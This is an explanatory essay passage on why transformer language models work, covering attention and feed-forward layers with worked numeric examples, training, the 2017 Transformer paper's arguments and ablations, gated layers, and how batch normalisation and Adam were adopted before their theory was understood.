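# Why transformers work: deep learning's successes ahead of its theory

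## What is a transformer, and what would it mean to explain why it works?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, with many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the outputs are good. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. The original model is called "the Transformer", with a capital letter, and many variants have followed it.

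Engineers found the transformer's design, and most later improvements to it, largely by trial and error. No accepted theory explains why it works as well as it does. Such a theory's contents would depend on what a transformer is, and the design is surprisingly simple.

### The parts

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie", which is 36 tokens long when split into characters and 7 when split into words. Current practice is to use a vocabulary of common fragments, such as "ing" and "pre", and to include single characters so that any word can be spelled. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of numbers (512 in the 2017 model) that training adjusts along with the network's other parameters. The network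 adds another vector for the token's position, because otherwise word order would make no difference.

In an attention layer, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The network multiplies each position's vector by three matrices of parameters, which gives three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. To find how heavily one position draws on another, it takes the dot product of the one's query and the other's key, that is, it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

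Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing as that number increases. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

A small example shows every step. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026), a complete miniature transformer in 200 lines of code, learns to invent first names, and his guide to it uses the name "emma". Suppose the network has received e, m, m and must predict the next letter. Suppose also that each vector has two entries, with invented values: (1, 0) for the e, (0, 1) for the first m and (1, 1) for the second. The two m's have different vectors because the vectors also encode position. Let the query matrix flip the sign of the second entry, the key matrix double the first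 entry, and the value matrix change nothing. The query at the last position is then (1, −1), and the remaining steps are arithmetic on these values.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.62 |
| m | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.71 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| m (current) | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.31 |

The exponentials add up to 6.63, and dividing each one by that sum gives its weight. The output at the last position is 0.62 × (1, 0) + 0.07 × (0, 1) + 0.31 × (1, 1) = (0.93, 0.38). The vowel e contributes most. If training had produced matrices like these, they would carry information about an earlier vowel to the position where the model makes its next prediction.

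The network then adds this output to the vector that was already there, which gives (1.93, 1.38). This addition is called a residual connection, and it lets each layer amend the vector instead of replacing it. Next, normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The simplest form divides by the root mean square of the entries, here about 1.68, which gives (1.15, 0.82). The 2017 model used a version that also subtracts the mean, and it normalised after each sub-layer, computing LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, normalises before each sub-layer instead.

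The example has a single attention "head", whose output is the weighted average (0.93, 0.38). The 2017 model ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer. Each head had its own matrices and used queries, keys and values with 64 entries. The model combined the heads' outputs using one more matrix, then applied the residual addition and normalisation once to the combined result.

The feed-forward layer is simpler:

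FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of parameters, and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of them. In the 2017 model, this layer expands 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and brings the result back to 512. Without the zeroing, the two matrix multiplications would be equivalent to a single one. Many recent models instead use a gated layer, which multiplies two linear transformations of its input element by element. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced the SwiGLU variant, (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, where ⊗ is the element-by-element product, V here is another parameter matrix, and Swish is a smooth function similar to setting negatives to zero. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-LLM, two of the open model families that *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes, both use SwiGLU layers, the simpler normalisation and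 a newer way of encoding position.

A transformer stacks several such pairs of layers. At the top, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. The 2017 model had two stacks of six layers, one to process the source sentence and one to generate the translation. GPT models keep only the second stack, in which each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not later ones.

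### Training

The parameters start as random numbers, so the first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is zero if p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0.

Karpathy trains his program on a file of about 32,000 names. There are 27 possible tokens, the letters plus a marker for the start and end of a name, so a network that gives all 27 the same probability has a loss of log 27, or about 3.3. After 1,000 training steps the loss is around 2.37. This means the network typically gives the correct token a probability of about 9 per cent, up from about 4, which is enough for the program to produce names such as "karia" and "vialan".

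What brings the loss down is gradient descent. For every parameter, the program computes how fast the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The list of all these rates is the gradient, and the program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇loss(θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters and η for the step size. Karpathy illustrates the rates with the toy function L = ab + a. At a = 2 and b = 3, L is 8; it rises by 4 per unit of a and by 2 per unit of b. With a step size of 0.1, one step takes a to 1.6 and b to 2.8, and L drops to 6.08. Training a language model means doing this with billions of parameters, usually with a refinement, Adam, that adapts the step for each parameter to its recent gradients.

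The goal of training is generalisation, which means good performance on data that training did not use. Researchers normally measure it on examples they have held back. Memorisation is hardly a concern in Karpathy's short run, because the program trains on only 1,000 of its 32,000 names and never uses the same entry twice. Larger networks that train on the same data many times can memorise it.

### Where the difficulty lies

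Phuong and Hutter describe an entire GPT, including its training and use, in fewer than 50 lines of pseudocode. Karpathy's version runs on an ordinary laptop in about a minute, and a reader can print all 4,192 of its parameters. Commercial models use vectors with more than 10,000 entries and have a hundred or more layers. They are trained on trillions of tokens of text, then trained further to turn a text-completer into an assistant. Karpathy thinks none of these differences changes the core algorithm.

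Some details of those models are secret. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that OpenAI has published no parameter counts for GPT-4 or its successors. But secrecy has little to do with the scientific problem, because nearly everything about some other large models is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a fully open model with 32 billion parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model whose developers released its weights from every major stage of training, along with the training code and the data mixtures. Even with enough hardware to look up any number in that model, nobody can tell from those numbers why it answers as it does.

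Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, frame the puzzle in terms of compression. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list of rules for Go, despite centuries of instructional books, and a network that plays Go well must somehow contain what the list would. They expect the same of any network that handles a complicated world. Much of what people know about balloons (rubber or foil, often in the hands of children or clowns) can't be derived from a principle and has to be stored. They conclude that the training recipe, which fits on a few pages, is a better thing to try to understand than the trained network. This is a good argument against hoping for a *complete* short description of a trained network, but a weaker one against partial descriptions, and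 they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing such networks.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, reach a similar diagnosis but are more hopeful. The architecture, data, task and learning rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight and gradient during training, which is more access than most sciences have. Deep learning is still hard to explain because these ingredients interact in a process with an enormous number of dimensions, and because no one has found a simple description of the data.

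### Six questions in one

Karpathy's guide gives a short answer to the question "Why does it work?" The optimiser nudges the parameters to lower the loss, and after many steps they settle into values that capture regularities in the data, such as that "q" and "u" tend to go together. This is a fair summary, but it assumes most of what a theorist would want explained. "Why does it work?" covers at least six questions, and answering one can leave the others unanswered.

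One question is what the network can represent, that is, whether any setting of its parameters performs the task. We can answer it by constructing such a setting or by proving that none exists. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects algorithms that people have written directly into a transformer's parameters, without training. For example, suppose the task is to report what fraction of the letters so far are vowels. If every query is zero, all scores are zero and every position gets equal weight. If the value is also 1 for a vowel and 0 for anything else, the weighted average is the fraction. So suitable parameters exist, though training might never reach them.

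Whether training reaches a low loss is a question of optimisation. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, and the loss of a deep network does not form a single bowl, so following the slope downhill is not guaranteed in general to reach a low loss. In practice, it repeatedly reaches one that is low enough. To explain this, a theorist would have to state conditions on the network's size, its starting values and the step size under which the loss must fall to a given level in a given number of steps. These conditions would also have to hold for networks that people train in practice, and the conditions in many elegant results do not.

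We would also need to explain generalisation, the ability to do well on new data. A lookup table of all 32,000 names would reproduce the training data perfectly but be useless for a new name. A large network has many parameter settings that fit its training data equally well, some of them not much better than lookup tables, yet training tends to reach settings that also do well on new data. The tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called the inductive bias of the architecture and its training method. Finding a measurable property of the data and the training run that predicts which networks will generalise would count as an explanation.

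Performance also improves with scale, regularly enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, relating the loss to model size, data or computation. Explaining the law would mean using facts about language and the network to derive how quickly the loss falls, without measuring it first.

Asking why a transformer works can mean asking how the billions of numbers in a particular trained model turn a given prompt into a given reply. Mechanistic interpretability studies this question. Theorems about transformers in general won't help much here. An answer has to describe a mechanism in the model, such as "this attention head carries information about the last vowel to the current position." An experimenter must then test that description by changing the head's numbers and checking that the output changes as the description implies.

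The remaining question is why transformers outperform other architectures. A theorem about generalisation that covers every wide network can't answer this, because it also covers the architectures that transformers outperform. The evidence has to come from matched comparisons, with the same data, the same computation and equal care in tuning, and from ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component to see what it contributed. Comparisons also need a stated unit, because a design can perform better than another per parameter but worse per hour on a given chip. Part of a design's success may therefore be due to the chip it runs on.

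### Predicting, explaining and guaranteeing

Answers to any of these questions can also predict, explain or guarantee, and baking bread shows the difference. A baker who has made the same loaf for years can predict, without knowing any biology, that the dough will double in about two hours in her kitchen. She relies on her record of past loaves, which is little use in a colder kitchen. The explanation is that yeast feeds on sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps. Knowing this, she can work out why Tuesday's loaf stayed flat (the water was hot enough to kill the yeast), even though she did not predict it. Accounts after the event are easy to produce, and one that would have fitted a risen loaf just as well explains nothing. A guarantee would state that any dough with at least a given amount of live yeast, kept between two stated temperatures, will rise by at least a quarter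 in three hours. Because it has to cover the worst dough within those limits, it understates the rise of the usual dough, which doubles.

A scaling law describes how performance has improved with scale without explaining why. Classical learning theory proved guarantees for simple models, but Simon and colleagues observe that deep networks perform better than those guarantees can account for. They see a theory emerging that favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over strict bounds on the worst case. That makes sense for someone designing the next model, but it is less helpful to anyone who needs to know that a system will never do a particular thing, since a prediction can be accurate on average and still miss rare exceptions.

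## What did the Transformer's authors say about why it works?

Vaswani and colleagues gave reasons for their design in a section of the 2017 paper called "Why Self-Attention". Self-attention is attention among the positions of a single text, as in the "emma" example. Most of the reasons concern speed. The leading translation systems of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and update a running summary after each. Step 50 can't start until step 49 has finished, so extra processors don't shorten the wait. Many of these systems also used attention, which the Transformer's designers kept when they dropped the recurrence.

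### The arguments

They compared attention with recurrent and convolutional layers. In the table, n is the number of tokens, d is the number of entries in each vector, and w is the small number of neighbouring positions that a convolutional layer combines. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Layer | Computation | Steps that must run in sequence | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
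| Self-attention | n²d | 1 | 1 |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | wnd² | 1 | log n to base w, at best |

For a sentence of 50 tokens and vectors of 512 entries, attention needs about 1.3 million operations per layer and recurrence about 13 million. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and beyond that attention needs more. *Attention Is All You Need* acknowledged this and noted that sentences in translation are usually shorter. Inputs have since grown. In February 2025, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that current models could take in millions of tokens. At a million tokens and 10,000 entries per vector, attention needs a hundred times as many operations as recurrence by this count, so the first argument now favors recurrence.

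The second argument is that an attention layer can process all the positions in a sentence at once during training, whereas a recurrent layer must process them one at a time.

The third is about distance. In a recurrent network, information about the first word has to pass through 49 updates to reach the fiftieth, while attention carries it there in one step. The authors cited older research for the claim that shorter paths make long-range connections easier to learn, but did not test it by varying the path length. They also acknowledged a drawback, that a weighted average blurs the things it combines, and used several attention heads to counteract it.

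The arithmetic in the table shows that a Transformer should train quickly on parallel hardware, but not that it will translate well. Convolutional layers also need only one sequential step, so parallelism alone can't explain why the Transformer beat the convolutional translation models.

### The measurements

The evidence that the Transformer beat earlier models is its BLEU scores, which measure how much a machine's wording overlaps with human translations. On English to German, the larger of two Transformers scored 28.4, while the best earlier result was 26.36, from an ensemble of convolutional networks (several networks that translate jointly). The smaller Transformer scored 27.3, and the authors estimated that training it took less than a twentieth of the ensemble's computation.

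The French result is less clear because versions of the paper report different scores. The conference version by Vaswani and colleagues gives 41.0 in its abstract and results table. A later revision gives 41.8 in both places but still has 41.0 in the text. Both scores beat the best earlier single network, at 40.56, but only 41.8 beats the best earlier ensemble, at 41.29. The smaller Transformer scored 38.1, below every earlier system the paper lists for French.

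They also tried the design on a different task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences. With little tuning, a four-layer version scored 91.3, compared with 88.3 to 91.7 for the four earlier parsers listed under the same training conditions. By August 2017, the team was already applying the Transformer to images and video (Google Research, 2017).

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the authors changed the smaller model in various ways and measured English-to-German translation again, on a different test set. These are some of the results:

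| Change | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8 |
| 1 attention head instead of 8 | 24.9 |
| 32 attention heads | 25.4 |
| Keys of 16 entries instead of 64 | 25.1 |
| 2 layers per stack instead of 6 | 23.7 |
| 8 layers per stack | 25.5 |
| Feed-forward layer twice as wide | 26.2 |
| No dropout | 24.6 |
| Learned position vectors instead of fixed ones | 25.7 |

Dropout, which discourages memorisation by setting randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, mattered more here than the number of heads. "Attention Is All You Need" gives no figures for variation between runs, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 may be noise. For instance, the model with eight layers per stack predicted held-out text slightly better than the one with six but got a lower BLEU score.

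Most of these trials change the size of a part. None of the published ones removes the feed-forward layers, the residual connections or the normalisation, so they don't show what those parts contribute. The authors' explanations also have less support than their measurements. Using a single head lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU, but they give no evidence for their explanation that averaging stops a single head from attending to several kinds of information at once. For positions, they used fixed patterns of sine and cosine waves, on the hypothesis that these would make relative distances easy to learn. Learned vectors did about as well. The authors kept the waves because these might work better on sentences longer than any in training, but they did not test this.

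### The square root of d_k

The authors were most open about guessing when they explained why attention divides its scores by √d_k. Another group had found that, with long keys, unscaled dot products did worse than a slower method that scores each query-key pair with a small neural network. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they "suspect" this happens because long keys produce large dot products, which push softmax into a region where its gradients are tiny.

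A footnote supports the first half of this. Suppose the entries of a query q and a key k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The dot product is the sum of d_k terms of the form qᵢkᵢ. Because the entries are independent, each term has mean E[qᵢ]E[kᵢ] = 0 and variance E[qᵢ²]E[kᵢ²] = 1. The variances of independent terms add up, so

Var(q · k) = d_k

and the standard deviation, the typical size of a dot product, is √d_k.

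In the 2017 model d_k is 64, so a typical dot product is about 8 in size. If two positions have scores of 8 and 0, softmax gives them weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, so the second position contributes almost nothing. Dividing by √64 = 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, and the weights into 0.73 and 0.27.

Dividing the dot products affects training by changing the slope of softmax. With two positions, a weight p changes with its own score at the rate p(1 − p). That rate is about 0.0003 without the division and 0.197 per unit of the scaled score with it. The latter equals 0.025 per unit of the original dot product, so the division makes the slope used in gradient descent about 73 times as steep.

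This is a good argument about random vectors, and queries and keys are close to random when training begins. Training then makes them depend on each other, so the assumption of independence fails. The division also doesn't let the network represent anything new, since training could get the same effect by dividing every entry of the query matrix by eight. If the suspicion is right, the division helps optimisation. The paper doesn't compare Transformers with and without it.

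### The gated layer and "divine benevolence"

Shazeer, one of the eight authors, published his paper on gated layers in February 2020. It has no section like "Why Self-Attention". He compared the standard feed-forward layer, without its added vectors b₁ and b₂, with several gated ones. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the original gated layer in 2016. It passes one of its two transformations of the input through σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and each result controls how much of the matching entry in the other transformation gets through. Shazeer also tried other functions in place of σ, and a "bilinear" version with no function.

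A gated layer has three matrices where the standard one has two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the width of the gated layers by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. With input vectors of 768 entries, both layers then have 4,718,592 parameters (2 × 768 × 3,072 in the standard layer and 3 × 768 × 2,048 in the gated one).

He put each layer into the same model, the base version of Google's T5, and trained it to fill in missing stretches of web text. The scores are log-perplexities (the average loss per token) on held-out text, so lower is better. The figures in brackets show the variation between runs.

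| Layer | Formula | 65,536 steps | 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | max(0, xW₁)W₂ | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | GELU(xW₁)W₂ | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | Swish(xW₁)W₂ | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | (σ(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂ | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | (xW ⊗ xV)W₂ | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | (max(0, xW) ⊗ xV)W₂ | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂ | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
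| GEGLU | (GELU(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂ | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

Swish(z) is zσ(z), and GELU(z), a similar curve, is z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

In the full-length runs, GEGLU beats the standard layer by 0.044, which means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 19.5 per cent instead of 18.7. The gain is modest but requires no extra parameters or computation. Shazeer measured the variation between runs only for the shorter ones, training four models of each kind. If the full-length runs vary about as little, the lead over the standard layer is real, but the gap of 0.003 between GEGLU and SwiGLU could easily be chance.

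The multiplication seems to matter more than the choice of activation function. Swapping in GELU or Swish without a gate brought no improvement after full-length training, while the bilinear layer, which has the multiplication but no activation function, got about two-thirds of GEGLU's gain. These results don't explain why multiplying helps.

Results after further training on language tasks were noisier. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, SwiGLU averaged 74.56 and the standard layer 72.76. On GLUE, an older collection, the bilinear layer scored 83.79, no better than the standard layer's 83.80.

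In his conclusion, Shazeer writes that the new layers are simple to implement and have no apparent computational drawbacks. He offers no explanation for why they seem to work, and writes, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence." Shazeer wrote this alone, nearly three years after the Transformer paper, about variants of one layer, though people often quote it as the Transformer authors' verdict on the Transformer.

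The sentence is also a joke, as is a footnote in which he gives "ML fairness" as one of his reasons for leaving out the added vectors that engineers call biases. Crediting God with everything doesn't explain gated layers in particular. But the first half of the sentence is a plain statement, and it fits the rest of the paper, which consists of formulas and test scores. The sentence can fairly be read as a sincere admission that one researcher had no explanation for one layer in 2020, but it is very weak evidence that nobody understands transformers.

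Engineers adopted the layer anyway. Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA both used SwiGLU, according to kikaben's 2023 blog post *SwiGLU*. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) call it the default feed-forward layer in modern language models, and say the reasons for its advantage are still unclear before proposing one. Queiruga, who also attempts an explanation in *Divine Benevolence is an x²*, writes that gated layers "now dominate frontier LLMs". Outsiders can check this for open models such as Qwen2.5, but not for models whose designs are secret.

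### What the authors have said since

When interviewers have asked Shazeer about the Transformer's success, he has talked mostly about hardware. In The Batch's *AI Transformed*, an undated interview from after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, he said that on current chips arithmetic is fast and moving data is slow. Multiplying one vector by a matrix of a million parameters takes a million multiplications, but the chip must also fetch a million numbers from memory, which he said takes 99 per cent of the time. If the chip multiplies a thousand vectors by the same matrix, it does a billion multiplications but fetches the parameters only once. A transformer in training gets a vector from every position in a sentence at once, while a recurrent network gets only one at a time from each sentence.

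He told Patel in 2025 that pretty much all of deep learning had taken off for roughly this reason. He also said that transformers largely lose the advantage when they generate text, because they produce one token at a time. When asked what AI would look like if arithmetic took far more resources than moving data, Dean suggested that it would do many more lookups in very large memories.

This account deserves some weight because it matches what the authors wrote in 2017, before anyone knew how successful the design would be. It explains how researchers could train transformers on so much text, but not why so much training produces good translations or anything else of value.

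The authors' recollections also show how much of the work was trial and error. At a 2024 conference run by the chip maker NVIDIA, Llion Jones recalled that the team had been removing parts of the model, expecting its performance to drop, and "to our surprise it started getting better." He was speaking seven years later, and the published ablations don't include those trials. But his account is consistent with a note in the 2017 paper that credits Niki Parmar with building and testing "countless model variants". Shazeer told Patel that an idea a brilliant researcher feels certain about has perhaps a 2 per cent chance of working. He also said that even bugs sometimes improve a model and lead to a discovery.

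None of the speakers at the conference treated the design as final. Aidan Gomez said that the world needs something better than the transformer. Jakob Uszkoreit wanted future models to spend less effort on easy problems and more on hard ones. Shazeer compared recurrent networks to the steam engine and transformers to internal combustion. The industrial revolution could have run on steam, he said, but "it would just have been a pain." On that view, recurrent networks might have reached similar results with much more difficulty.

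## How often has deep learning practice run ahead of its theory?

Engineers adopted gated layers and several other standard parts of neural networks before anyone could explain them. Nobody has counted the cases, but two of the best known are batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser. Later experiments contradicted the original explanation of batch normalisation. The proof published with Adam turned out to be wrong, and engineers went on using the optimiser. Both methods appeared when neural networks were already popular. Before that, researchers had neglected neural networks for years, partly because they came with no guarantees.

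### Methods with guarantees

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, recalled in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* (2017) that the machine-learning community abandoned neural networks for over ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. He blamed a preference for methods with a convex loss. Such a loss has no dips where gradient descent could get stuck above the lowest point, so theorists can prove that training will succeed. Unlike neural networks, support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two classes of examples, have a convex loss.

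Fitting the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) illustrates the guarantee and what can happen without it. The squared error of a straight line is convex, so gradient descent with small steps will find the best line, y = 2/3, whose mean squared error is 0.22. A small neural network, max(0, ux) + max(0, vx), fits all three points exactly when u = 1 and v = −1. It also fits them with the two values swapped, but halfway between these settings, at u = v = 0, the error is 0.67, so the loss is not convex. If training starts at u = 0.5 and v = −0.5, it reaches the perfect fit. If it starts at u = 0.3 and v = 0.2, it stops at an error of 0.33, which is worse than the line.

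So the worry about neural networks was reasonable. But the guarantee was only of the lowest loss a given model could reach, which might still be high.

LeCun worked on neural networks himself, so he is not a neutral source. *Headroom for AI development*, a blog post about choosing research problems, also describes deep learning displacing support vector machines and the hidden Markov models on which speech researchers had spent decades. It attributes such delays to researchers who fixed on one architecture for short-term success, so the demand for guarantees was probably not the only cause.

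The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published their results on ImageNet, a test in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network had no more of a convergence guarantee than earlier ones. According to Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, the 2012 paper proposed several techniques without ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to measure their effect, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. They add that the results were so significant, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the ablations was perhaps not worthwhile.

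### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a way to train networks faster. Each training step uses a small set of examples, called a mini-batch. For each number that a layer computes, their method takes its values across the mini-batch and rescales them:

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)

y = γx̂ + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the values in the mini-batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts γ and β, so the network can undo the rescaling if that lowers the loss. If four images give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, and the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A transformer normalises each example without using the others.

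Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation with a proposed explanation of why it works. Each layer's input comes from the layers before it, and training keeps changing those layers, so a later layer has to keep adjusting as the distribution of its inputs changes. They called this change "internal covariate shift" and argued that batch normalisation speeds up training by reducing it. As evidence, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and tracked the distribution of one typical value in its last hidden layer. With batch normalisation, that distribution was steadier and the network was more accurate, but this doesn't show that the steadier distribution caused the higher accuracy.

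Their evidence that the method works is much better. They added it to Inception, an image network, and counted the training steps the modified network took to match the original's best accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the step size, and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
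| Also 30 times the step size, and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure, 14 times fewer steps, comes from the third row, which also reflects other changes, including removing dropout and shuffling the examples more thoroughly. Batch normalisation alone cut the steps by a factor of 2.3. It also accounts for some of the remaining reduction, because the original network's parameters grew without limit when the step size was multiplied by five.

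Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image network with batch normalisation, adding random noise to every normalised value and changing the noise's mean and variance at each step. This put back the shift that batch normalisation was supposed to remove, and made the inputs to the layers less stable than in a network with no normalisation. Yet the noisy network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one without it.

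This is hard to reconcile with the idea that batch normalisation works by keeping the inputs steady. It doesn't prove that shifting inputs are harmless, because the same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training. The difference may arise because adding a constant to a layer's inputs adds a constant to its weighted sums, and the next batch normalisation subtracts that constant.

They also tried a definition of the shift that is closer to what training does. For each layer, they computed the gradient before and after updating all the layers below. If those updates disturb the layer, the two gradients will differ. According to the original explanation, batch normalisation should reduce this difference, but it left the difference about the same or increased it. In a 25-layer network without activation functions, the two gradients nearly agreed without batch normalisation and were almost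 uncorrelated with it, although the normalised network trained far better.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, so that the gradient stays accurate over a longer step. A loss with one parameter shows why this would help. If the loss is ½hθ², where h is the curvature, its gradient is hθ, and a step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηh. This brings θ closer to the minimum only if η is less than 2/h. Reducing the curvature from 10 to 1 therefore raises the limit on the step size from 0.2 to 2. When the researchers moved along the gradient early in training, the gradient changed nearly a hundred times less in the network with batch normalisation than in the one without it.

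They supported this with a theorem. Let gᵢ be the rate at which the loss changes with one of a layer's outputs on example i, and let g be the list of these rates for all m examples in the mini-batch. Inserting batch normalisation after that layer gives a new list, ĝ, that satisfies

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²)(‖g‖² − (1/m)(Σgᵢ)² − (1/m)(Σgᵢx̂ᵢ)²)

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The first subtracted term is the part of the gradient that would move all m values up or down together, and the second is the part that would spread them out or squeeze them. Normalisation cancels both kinds of change, so they no longer affect the loss. The bound ensures a smaller gradient as long as γ is no larger than σ, and σ tends to be large in practice. But it describes one added layer at one moment, with γ and β held fixed, whereas real networks have many such layers and training changes all of them at once.

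The new account has better evidence than the old one, though much of it is again a correlation between smoothness and faster training. Santurkar and colleagues found that other ways of rescaling smoothed the loss and helped training about as much as batch normalisation did, even though some of them made the inputs shift *more* than in an unnormalised network. They concluded that the benefit of batch normalisation might be "somewhat serendipitous". Their account mainly explains optimisation. The normalised network also did better on new images (83 per cent correct against 80), but they offered only a conjecture about why.

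### Adam

Leaving out two small corrections, Adam, the usual refinement of gradient descent for language models, updates each parameter as follows:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/√v

Here g is the current gradient, m is a running average of recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. β₁ and β₂ control how quickly older gradients fade from m and v. Because Adam divides by √v, a parameter with consistently small gradients still moves at a reasonable pace.

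Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced Adam with a theorem that it converges on convex losses. In 2018, Reddi and colleagues showed in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* that the proof was wrong and gave examples on which Adam fails to converge. The main error was essentially to assume that a parameter's effective step size, η/√v, never grows. It can grow because v, a running average of squared gradients, shrinks after a large gradient fades from the average.

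Suppose a parameter's gradients repeat in the cycle 3, −1, −1. They add up to 1, so the parameter should go down. If m and v depended only on the latest gradient, Adam would divide each gradient by its own size and take steps of −η, +η and +η, so the parameter would go up. Averaging over more gradients prevents the problem in this particular cycle, but a rarer large gradient can still cause it.

Reddi and colleagues proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which stops the effective step size from growing in this way. Its proof was also flawed. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) identified the flaw, fixed the proof for some settings, and proposed a modified algorithm for the rest. Even a correct proof may not apply to the algorithm as people run it. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), a review, notes that AMSGrad's proof requires β₁ to decrease during training,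 while practitioners typically keep it constant.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) observes that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees. This is more defensible than it sounds, because engineers had adopted Adam for its results, and the theorem was about convex losses, so even a correct proof would have established little about neural networks. Theorists have meanwhile found narrower conditions under which Adam does converge, for example when β₁ and β₂ are chosen to suit a problem that is already fixed.

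Whether Adam converges is also a separate question from why it beats plain gradient descent on language models. The usual comparison is with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient from a mini-batch but doesn't divide by √v. Researchers long assumed that transformers need Adam, but *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reported that SGD can outperform Adam on transformer language models when the mini-batches are small, and that no earlier explanation directly accounts for this.

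*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) extended the comparison to images, genomes and molecular graphs, and to networks other than transformers. As the mini-batches grew, the advantage shifted from SGD to Adam, and the shift depended on the combination of data and architecture. So language or attention alone can't explain the gap. Large mini-batches are common because they let many processors work at once, so some of Adam's lead may come from the hardware, as some of the transformer's does.

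Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht suggested in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that practitioners adjust their architectures until gradient descent or Adam can train them. If so, Adam may train today's networks well partly because researchers dropped architectures it couldn't train.

### The "alchemy" dispute

Rahimi and Recht wrote that addendum to explain a speech. In December 2017 they received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an older paper on random features, a method that avoids the non-convex training of neural networks. Rahimi, then at Google, said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but pointed out that science had to dismantle their theories. He was uneasy that systems governing healthcare and public debate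 rested on that kind of knowledge.

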